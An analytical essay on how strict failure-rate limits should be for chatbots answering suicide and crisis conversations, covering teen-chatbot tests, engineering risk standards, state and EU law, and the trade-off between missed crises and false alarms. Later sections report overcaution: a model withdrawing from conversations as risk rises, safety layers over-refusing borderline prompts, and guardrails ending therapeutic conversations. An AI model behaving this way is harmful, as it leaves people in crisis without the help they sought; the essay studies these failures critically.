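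OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and has since added this to its help pages. It also argued that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute replied that some, but not all, of its test accounts had passed the three-hour mark. None produced an alert, so the delay can explain only some of the failures.

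*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users over the same period. That could be true even if ChatGPT named hotlines less often in the institute's test, because the total can rise when more teenagers are in crisis or when ChatGPT shows hotlines in more conversations that don't need them. In the institute's test, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, none of which warranted them. To settle the dispute, OpenAI would have to publish how many crisis conversations took place and how many of them led to a referral.

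The institute's funding gives readers another reason to want the underlying data. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its $20 million annual budget. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, says that companies have no influence over the institute's tests or what it publishes. The ChatGPT rating does not suggest leniency towards a funder, but OpenAI's competitors also fund the institute. The institute also did not calculate how often its graders agreed, so outsiders can't tell how much the scores depend on who graded the replies.

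### Whether 95% is too low

On the invented service, a 95% success rate would mean 900 missed crises a year, five times the placeholder limit for severe failures. That rate applies to clear disclosures, which are the easiest to detect, so a chatbot that misses one in 20 of them will probably miss a larger share of the people who only hint at danger.

Defenders of the figure can reply that it is a minimum for test cases, which testers write to probe for weaknesses, and not a prediction of how the product will perform with real users. A product that falls below the minimum fails, but meeting it doesn't rule out rejection on other grounds. Under the institute's own approach, a severe harm can still determine a product's rating however well it performs elsewhere.

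This defence is reasonable, but a test can also be easier than real life. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies in brief exchanges but deteriorated sharply in longer conversations. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney also concedes on the institute's behalf that grading rules may reflect only one team's judgement, that a researcher with a test account is not a teenager, and that the product may have changed by the time the results appear.

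Failing any product that scores below 95% is therefore defensible, but a higher score doesn't show that a product is safe. A developer that treats 95% as a target could stop improving its product there, which would leave hundreds of people on the invented service without help every year. Verifying a stricter threshold would take far more test cases, which may be one practical reason for starting at 95%.

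### How engineers derive a limit

Safety engineers usually start from the harm they are willing to tolerate and work back to a failure rate. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says as a guideline that an activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Regulators treat a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

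If a second safety check halved the invented service's 360 missed crises a year, and each missed crisis added a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the check would prevent 0.18 expected deaths a year. At an illustrative value of £2 million per death prevented, the benefit would be £360,000. The operator could reject the check only if its cost were grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so a cost of £400,000 wouldn't be reason enough. If "grossly" meant three times, the operator would have to pay up to about £1.1 million. This principle gives a developer a reason to keep improving a system after it has met a fixed threshold.

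IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, turns a tolerable risk into a safety integrity level. Take a chemical tank that would burst about once in 10 years without protection and kill someone each time. If the operator will tolerate one such death in 20,000 years, the protective system may fail in only 1 of every 2,000 emergencies. That 0.05% failure rate falls within level 3:

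| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures each time the system is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A chatbot that missed 5% of clear disclosures would be in the weakest band. The comparison is loose because these bands apply to protective systems that operate no more than about once a year. For systems used more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The invented service would get about two crises an hour, though any one user might have only one in a year.

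Aviation regulators are much stricter. They require any failure that would be catastrophic for a large aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this number on accident history. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one in a billion. They also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

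### What carries over to conversation

Developers can borrow parts of this approach. They can set stricter limits for worse outcomes, as the invented service's severity scale does, and divide each limit among the possible causes. If the service limits critical failures to 0.1% and identifies ten ways they can happen, it could allow 0.01% for each.

The ban on designs that depend on a single component is useful too. A developer could check conversations with a separate classifier so that a user's safety doesn't depend on the chatbot alone. If each misses 5% of crises independently, both will miss only 0.25%. But if both were trained on similar data and miss the same indirect hints, the share missed by both could stay close to 5%.

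The aviation limit itself does not carry over to AI conversations. A catastrophic failure in flight will probably kill many people, while most missed crises don't lead to a death. One in a billion is also a rate per hour, and a conversation has no natural equivalent to an hour of flight.

Open conversation also lacks conditions that engineers rely on. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve might fail, and everyone can agree whether it opened, but people can describe a crisis in countless ways, and clinicians disagree about what counts as an adequate reply. Many machines also have a safe state, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor, whereas a chatbot that stops replying may leave someone in danger without help.

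Even in engineering, failure probabilities mainly describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software faults are design mistakes, which recur whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 and aviation's software standard, DO-178C, therefore specify how developers must design, review and test safety software, with stricter methods for more dangerous functions, rather than relying on a failure probability for the software itself. Testers can, however, estimate an AI model's failure rate by sampling conversations, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of conversation they sampled.

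### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

The engineers' method still gives a developer a way to calculate a threshold. Let H be the number of deaths a year that it would tolerate as a result of missed crises, N the number of crisis conversations a year, and q the chance that a failure leads to a death that an adequate response would have prevented. The expected number of deaths is N × p × q, where p is the failure rate. Setting this equal to H and solving for p gives:

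p = H ÷ (N × q)

The invented service has 18,000 crisis conversations a year. Suppose its developer sets H at 0.1, or one expected death every ten years. That is not a promise of ten years without a death, because the chance of at least one in any given year would still be about 10%. The threshold then depends on q:

| Assumed value of q | Highest failure rate (p) | Missed crises allowed a year |
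|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.56% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056% | 10 |
| 1 in 25 | 0.014% | 2.5 |

No one has measured q well. Litman estimated that at most four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide. This suggests a rough ceiling of 1 in 25 for q in an average suicidal crisis, because missing a crisis can hardly add more than the person's whole risk. The true value could be far lower. The threshold changes in proportion to q, so a developer that doesn't know q should publish results for a range of values and base its limit on the highest plausible one.

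Medical emergencies should have a separate, stricter threshold. Suppose q, the chance that a failure causes a death, is 1 in 20 in the service's 1,000 emergency conversations and 1 in 1,000 in its other 17,000 crisis conversations. To keep expected deaths at 0.1, a single limit on the failure rate would have to be 0.15%. Emergencies would then account for 75% of the expected deaths, although they make up only 6% of the conversations.

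The formula can also give the expected number of deaths for a chosen success rate. At 95% success, the invented service would have an expected 0.9 deaths a year if q were 1 in 1,000, and 9 if q were 1 in 100. Any failure rate above zero implies a tolerable number of deaths. Some people will find it offensive to name that number, but writing it down lets others object to it.

If H is fixed for the whole service, the threshold becomes stricter as the service grows. If the service grew tenfold and H stayed at 0.1, the highest acceptable failure rate would fall from 0.56% to 0.056%. The largest chatbots would need a nearly perfect record, even though their users might be no worse off than those of a small company. If the developer instead raised H in proportion to the number of users, the threshold would stay the same, but the number of deaths would rise.

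A limit on each person's risk avoids this choice. If someone has n crisis conversations a year and r is the highest added risk of death they should face, the failure rate must not exceed r ÷ (n × q). With the British limit of 1 in 10,000, two crisis conversations a year and a q of 1 in 1,000, the maximum failure rate is 5%, which happens to be what the Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum allows. The result changes greatly with n and q. For someone with 20 crisis conversations a year, the maximum falls to 0.5%, and if q is 1 in 100 as well, it falls to 0.05%.

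A developer could calculate both limits and adopt the stricter one. If no available model meets it, the developer can try to lower q, for example by connecting users directly to a counsellor so that a poor reply is less likely to be the last help they receive.

### What state laws require

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which they define as chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. This definition can include general-purpose chatbots. Neither state's law sets a maximum failure rate.

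California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Regulators won't be able to calculate a failure rate from this count, because a high number could reflect good detection, many users in crisis or many false alarms.

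New York's first law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires them to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. In October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed another law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features, such as encouraging secrecy or unhealthy behaviour, when a companion chatbot interacts with a minor. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and penalties can include shutting the chatbot down, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, notes that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined.

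The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. By September, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in Hawaii, California and New York were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, but the comparison identifies no required detection rate.

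Oregon's law requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what the chatbot does when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources. Hawaii's requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Connecticut comes closest to requiring zero failures. Its law forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this could exclude nearly every system that generates its own replies, because almost any of them can produce a harmful reply at some low rate. Courts may have to decide how likely a harmful interaction must be before it counts as foreseeable, and a failure rate could become evidence even though the law doesn't include one.

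### Adam's Law

California's newer statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires more evidence than SB 243. OpenAI supported SB 1119, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start that July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

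The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any evaluation of each listed harm. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a linked parent, unless notifying the parent could seriously endanger the child.

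Independent audits begin by January 2029 and recur every two years, although companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports whether the operator has set and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the testing behind its safety measures. An operator with a 90% detection rate could therefore have to show that figure to an auditor, but the law doesn't establish whether 90% is good enough.

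Earlier drafts went further. One required operators to assess the likelihood of each harm, and another required them to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. Legislators replaced the first requirement with a summary of evaluation results and dropped the second, under which a court would have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable.

### The FDA and the European Union

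In the United States, chatbots that diagnose or treat illness can count as medical devices, which the FDA regulates. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, including what evidence makers should provide before release and how to monitor the devices afterwards. The committee advises the FDA but can't make rules. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, which it usually doesn't regulate as devices if they pose little risk. Neither the meeting nor the guidance set a maximum failure rate for crisis conversations. A general-purpose chatbot may not count as a medical device if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

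The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a number. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, and their makers must declare that level in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires makers to test these systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The maker must therefore choose a threshold, but the law doesn't specify what it should be.

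The high-risk category includes systems for triaging emergency patients and many AI medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot that happens to receive a message about chest pain would not usually qualify. Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

### Whether laws should set a number

Lawmakers have good reasons to hesitate before writing a fixed threshold into law. A failure rate means little until people agree on what counts as a failure, who grades it and which conversations to test, and a statute is hard to amend when testing methods improve. A company could also meet a legal detection rate by choosing easy test cases or by showing a hotline to almost everyone. Software safety standards in other industries rely heavily on procedures too.

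However, a company can follow a procedure and still fail users. ChatGPT already had a system for recognising crises and referring teenagers to help when, in the institute's test, it missed more than a quarter of the warranted referrals. If a law requires only a protocol, a regulator has no obvious way to decide whether that result breaks the law.

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harm to minors. Parents who campaigned for stronger protection object that this wording leaves too much to technology companies (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). The advocacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked the state for stronger rules.

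Businesses dislike the uncertainty as well. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding and doesn't define such violations. The Chamber wants the rules to distinguish systemic or uncorrected failures from isolated errors.

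A failure rate is one way to draw that distinction. A chatbot that fails in 2 of 10,000 crisis conversations may well be making isolated errors, but one that fails in 500 has a systemic problem, whatever its written policy. A numerical limit could therefore protect careful companies as well as users.

Lawmakers could let each developer set its own threshold for each level of severity, but require it to define a failure, publish the thresholds, explain the tolerable harm they are based on and submit the results to an independent auditor. This would extend the EU's approach to chatbots outside the high-risk category, and developers could publish the figures in California's risk assessments. Developers might choose lenient thresholds at first, but regulators could compare them and later set a minimum based on what the better systems achieve. A limit on critical failures should come first, because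 experts are more likely to agree that a chatbot must not provide a method of suicide than on how warmly it should respond.

### Shared guidance from the Partnership on AI

Common definitions would make any of these rules easier to apply, and the Partnership on AI is trying to develop them. Its March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices brought together more than 50 people, including clinicians, researchers, AI company staff and people who had experienced suicidal crises. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that the workshop aimed to identify practices the participants already agreed on, such as providing crisis resources, and turn them into detailed guidance. The longer-term plan includes a shared set of expected behaviours, common grading rules and ways to report results without exposing users' conversations.

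One participant in the consultations suggested treating chatbots as "gatekeepers" rather than as emergency services, which would change what the threshold measures. Gatekeepers are members of the public whom crisis organisations train to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Testers would then count a failure if the chatbot didn't ask, persuade or refer, but would not expect a full clinical assessment. By that standard, the fact that ChatGPT for Teens almost entirely stopped asking questions would be a serious fault, even where its reply named a hotline.

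The project began with English-language material, mostly from the United States, and did not initially focus on enforcement or liability. AI companies took part, which makes the guidance more likely to be adopted but may discourage demanding standards. Saltz and Leibowicz list six matters on which the industry lacks agreement. These include how to identify suicidal thoughts, when to involve a human and how to measure safety over time, but not the highest acceptable failure rate.

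## Weighing missed crises against false alarms

A product that treats every conversation as a crisis would meet any limit on missed crises, but it would be useless. A threshold therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, and the developer has to decide how many extra false alarms it will accept to catch one more crisis.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the service adds a detector that catches 95% of crises and correctly clears 99% of other conversations. In a month, it produces these results:

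| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| No alarm | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are real, so the detector's precision, also called its positive predictive value, is 12.5%. Most alarms are false even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary conversations, because the service has 666 ordinary conversations for every crisis. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to clear 99.86% of ordinary conversations while still catching 95% of crises.

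Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from one service may not apply to another. Supportiv runs anonymous peer-support chats in which an AI model alerts human moderators to possible suicidal thoughts. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model raised 27,337 alarms in 2024 and that moderators agreed with 12,602 of them, a precision of 46%. The model caught 87.5% of the cases that moderators identified and raised no alarm for 90.5% of the rest.

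That detector is worse than the invented one on both measures, yet its precision is almost four times as high because suicidal thoughts are more common among Supportiv's users. People come to the service because they are struggling, and moderators found suicidal thoughts in about 8.5% of the cases compared. On the invented service, the same detector would raise about 94,700 false alarms a month, and one alarm in 73 would be real. The original figures may overstate the detector's accuracy, because moderators could see the alarms before making their own judgement. All the researchers are also current or former Supportiv employees.

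### How stricter detection changes the balance

A developer can make almost any detector miss fewer cases by having it react to weaker signs. Researchers tested this on 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot, which five clinical experts had labelled for suicide and crisis risk. They ran one language model with five increasingly sensitive prompts. The share of crises missed fell from 87% with the least sensitive prompt to 0% with the most sensitive, while false alarms rose.

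The second-strictest prompt caught 98.9% of crises. If that means it missed one, the set contained about 90 crises, and even a perfect score on 90 crises would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%. Strict prompts could also raise many false alarms. If the strictest prompt wrongly flagged a hypothetical 20% of ordinary conversations, the service would have 199,700 false alarms a month.

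The model made most of its errors on segments where the clinicians disagreed, so some of the false alarms were debatable. The researchers suggest running a strict detector separately from the chatbot, so that an alarm triggers extra safety measures while the chatbot keeps talking supportively.

Commercial chatbots show the same trade-off. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots judged how soon the person in each of 112 written psychiatric cases needed care. In 5.5% of emergencies, the chatbots recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. But they overstated the urgency in 54% of routine cases, and 763 of their 786 errors overall were overstatements. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

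Part of this problem is fixable. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. Adjusting the cutoffs for each chatbot improved accuracy without reducing the detection of emergencies, although the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

### The rule for escalating

Decision theory gives a way to choose the line. Let p be the probability that a conversation is a crisis, C(miss) the cost of failing to act in a real crisis, and C(false alarm) the cost of acting when there is none. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is better when

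p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. That is lower than the service's base rate of 0.15%, so without a detector, the rule would require the service to treat every conversation as a crisis.

A detector makes it possible to act selectively. After an alarm, the probability of a crisis is 12.5%, far above the cut-off. After a clear result, it is 75 ÷ 988,590, or about 1 in 13,000, well below the cut-off. Acting only on the alarms is therefore the right policy if a missed crisis is between about 7 and 13,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Because that range is so wide, people can disagree widely about how bad a false alarm is and still agree on what to do with this detector.

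The ratio has to be finite for the formula to be useful, though some people will object that any finite ratio equates a life with some number of false alarms. As the weight given to a miss approaches infinity, the cut-off approaches zero, and the service must escalate every conversation, because none has exactly zero probability of a crisis. An infinite weight also makes it impossible to compare detectors, since missing one crisis would be as bad as missing a thousand. And false alarms can themselves lead to deaths, for example if someone who has had an unwelcome one hides a later crisis. The weight given to a false alarm would then be infinite too, and the formula would have no answer.

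### Cost ratios that nobody chose

A chatbot that gives advice about emergencies acts as if a missed emergency is some number of times worse than a false alarm, even if its developer never set that ratio. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out the ratio for several models by asking each one how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. A model that tells patients to go to hospital even when it estimates a low probability that they need emergency care is acting as if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

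The ratios varied widely between models, and changed when the same model used more or less reasoning effort. Yet all the models in the main comparison were good at telling emergencies from other cases. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, a model would assign the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time.

Stating in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm often helped. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This was possible because the model had not been applying a consistent cut-off, so developers can sometimes reduce misses without causing more false alarms.

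Prompts are less dependable at the extreme ratios that crisis conversations require. Claude models shifted in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, especially at ratios such as 100 to 1. A developer who wants 1,000 to 1 would do better to have the model estimate a probability and apply the cut-off in ordinary code. The estimates must then be accurate at very low values. To check this, a developer would need to label about 10,000 conversations rated at 0.1% to expect ten crises. A chatbot's stated confidence is not an adequate substitute for these estimates. In the psychiatric test, chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including every missed emergency.

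Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio of the penalty for a missed crisis to the penalty for a false alarm is right everywhere, since a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably choose different ones. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, allows for this by scoring with different sets of penalties. One set assigns a penalty of 50 to a missed emergency, while another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, assigns a penalty of 8 to a needless escalation. The best model could change with the penalties, so a developer should state its ratio before it sees the results.

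### A separate cut-off for each response

"Acting" can mean anything from asking a question to sending the police, and a single cut-off can't suit both. A needless question costs the user a few seconds, so it is worth asking at a low probability. A needless police visit can frighten or endanger someone, so it requires much stronger evidence. The developer can apply the same formula to each step, comparing the extra good that the response does in a real crisis with the extra harm it does otherwise. With invented ratios, the service's cut-offs might be:

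| Response | Extra good in a crisis ÷ extra harm otherwise | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a direct question about safety | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Add a helpline number to the reply | 200 | 0.5% |
| Send the conversation to a human reviewer | 50 | 2% |
| Call the emergency services | 4 | 20% |

An alarm from the invented detector means a 12.5% probability of a crisis, which would justify the first three responses. Suppose the chatbot then asks whether the user is thinking about suicide, and 70% of flagged users in crisis say yes, as do 2% of other flagged users. A yes raises the probability of a crisis to 83%, while a no still leaves it at 4.2%, so a reviewer should read the conversation in either case. Reviewing it even after a no fits Insel's point that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked.

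Even an 83% probability of a crisis would not justify an emergency call, because the last cut-off has to apply to immediate danger, which is much rarer. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot whose alerts go to human clinicians. In the trial's second phase, clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts. Using a standard set of questions, they found no sign of suicide risk in 30 assessments, recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in only one.

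Sona's clinicians started trying to contact people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but reached only 73 of the 172 participants who triggered one. A human response that fails to reach most people does less good than you would expect from its place in the table. The developer should either improve contact, as the Sona team tried to do by adding text messages, or use a lower ratio in the calculation.

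The benefit of the mildest response, displaying a helpline number, is also uncertain. Insel notes that there is little evidence that it works. In the only study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called.

If a service has separate responses, the second limit can be a maximum number of false alarms for each response. The invented service might allow its reviewers up to ten false alarms for every real crisis, and its detector stays within that limit by producing seven. For emergency calls, the service might allow at most one needless call for every justified one.

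### What false alarms cost

Some developers treat false alarms as a very small burden. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents an AI model for screening conversations, argues that a false positive only requires a person to take a second look. That is a good reason to prefer false alarms to misses, but the reviews can add up to a lot of work. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the invented service's 11,410 monthly alarms, the work would take about 1,900 hours a month, or roughly 12 full-time staff. The workload also depends on the detector. Three AI judges that screened the same 3,000 items flagged 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of them, so the most sensitive would give reviewers about 50% more work than the least sensitive.

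False alarms can also strain helplines, which have limited staff and already leave some contacts unanswered. Suppose a third of the invented service's correctly flagged users called a helpline and only 5% of the wrongly flagged users did. The helpline would get 475 calls from people in crisis and about 500 from people who were not. The extra calls could delay help for someone in danger. *AcuityBench* (2026) points out a similar problem in medicine, where advice that is too urgent can fill emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

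An unwanted police visit is harder to quantify. In the Sona trial, the one participant who reported current suicidal thoughts also described concrete plans but declined a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the participant's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited the participant, who denied any intent to die. No one can tell whether the danger had passed or the participant was hiding it from the police. The clinician had strong grounds for the call, but if a chatbot's detector triggered visits directly, most would go to people who had given much weaker signs.

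The most serious harm from alerts may be that people stop confiding. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 and had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert to a human might have brought help, but someone who expected an alert might have told the chatbot nothing, and then no detector could have found the danger.

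Nobody knows how many people would react that way. The Sona trial is somewhat reassuring because 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians failed to reach in the first phase used the chatbot again, but they may have avoided talking about suicide when they did. In interviews with seven participants, people appreciated the contact, but it surprised several of them, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might call. They wanted a clearer warning when they signed up. A developer that plans to alert humans should give that warning and measure whether users disclose less.

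### Caution that makes a chatbot withdraw

A chatbot can also become over-cautious when the danger is real. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) examines this in OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. In the study, 43 US mental health clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or earlier self-harm. They then marked whether each of the model's 829 replies recognised the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

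The model's replies nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged people to seek support, but only 14% invited them to continue the conversation. Invitations also became rarer as risk factors accumulated. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh turn. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so the drop was not simply a failure to detect the danger.

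Clinicians would normally ask about suicide rather than withdraw. Judd and colleagues cite research suggesting that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. They warn that someone who turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma may experience its withdrawal as rejection and be less willing to seek help afterwards. The study did not test this effect on real users. It also tested only one older model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, so the rates may not apply to current chatbots.

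The finding still shows a weakness in tests that only count referrals, because a chatbot can pass them while steering people out of the conversation. Safeguards that end the conversation outright can do more damage. The review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* cites research in which guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

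Developers can make a system overcautious without meaning to. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety layer for mental health chatbots whose rules clinicians helped revise. On borderline prompts designed to reveal over-refusal, the revised version blocked 16% of replies, up from 6%. The clinicians' rule changes accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks. The rest came from new wording in the prompt that extracts facts for the rules to check. Developers therefore need to remeasure false alarms after every change, including changes that look purely technical.

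### Does the failure of suicide prediction apply to chatbots?

Clinicians have tried for decades to predict which patients will die by suicide, with poor results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, and correctly classed 91% to 95% of the others as low risk. Only 6% to 17% of the people they classed as high risk later had either outcome. The researchers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first.

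The likelihood ratio shows how much a positive result should change the odds. It is the share of true cases that a tool flags divided by the share of other people whom it flags:

odds after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 10, roughly the best in the review, a positive result raises the probability of suicide within a year from 0.01% to 0.1% in the general population, and from 2% to 17% among people who have just left hospital after self-harm.

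NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advised in 2022 against using risk assessment tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advised against using them to decide who gets treatment or who leaves hospital, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. Assessments should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. About 80% of mental health patients who die by suicide were rated low-risk at their last appointment, according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*. That figure alone doesn't prove the ratings are worthless, since most patients may be rated low-risk, but it shows the danger of withholding care because of a low rating.

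*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) criticizes NICE's advice for drawing firm conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. The larger review by Spittal and colleagues still supports NICE's position on machine learning, though most of its studies were of poor quality.

Recognising danger that someone is expressing now is easier than predicting a death months later, because the evidence is in the conversation and a person can check it by asking. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, created a test of this skill with 600 dialogues that clinicians annotated turn by turn. Of the test dialogues it received, Sona's detector flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 309 that contained no crisis. Those results imply a likelihood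 ratio of about 155, compared with 10 for the better prediction tools.

But the base-rate problem remains. With the same error rates, the invented service would have about 6,500 false alarms a month, and fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Because the sample was only 309, the true monthly number of false alarms could be anywhere from 2,000 to 23,000. The comparison also left out dialogues with weaker warning signs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

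Some chatbots also try to predict a crisis, not just recognize one. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a system that can ask patients directly whether they plan to kill themselves in the next few hours, but can also infer risk from their medical history, including painful diseases and sleep problems. Such an inference has the same weakness as the tools that NICE rejects, so it is a poor reason to call the police, though it may be a good reason to ask the patient a question.

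NICE's objection to using scores to ration care applies fully to chatbots. A detector that prompts a question or brings in a reviewer gives extra help to the people it flags. If the developer also used a low score to hide the helpline or shorten replies, the 75 people a month whom the hypothetical detector misses would get less help than they would without it.

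## Testing for failures too rare to see in an average

Most published scores for chatbots are averages, and a reasonable average can hide frequent dangerous replies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five AI models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. About 40% of the messages suggested a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or panic. Each model replied to every message three times, and an AI grader scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The results for the 139 messages about self-harm were:

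| Model | Mean score (1 to 5) | Replies that scored 1 | Replies that scored above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast | 3.73 | 17.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.75 | 2.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-4-scout | 4.10 | 4.8% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.70 | 1.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.90 | 1.2% | 97.6% |

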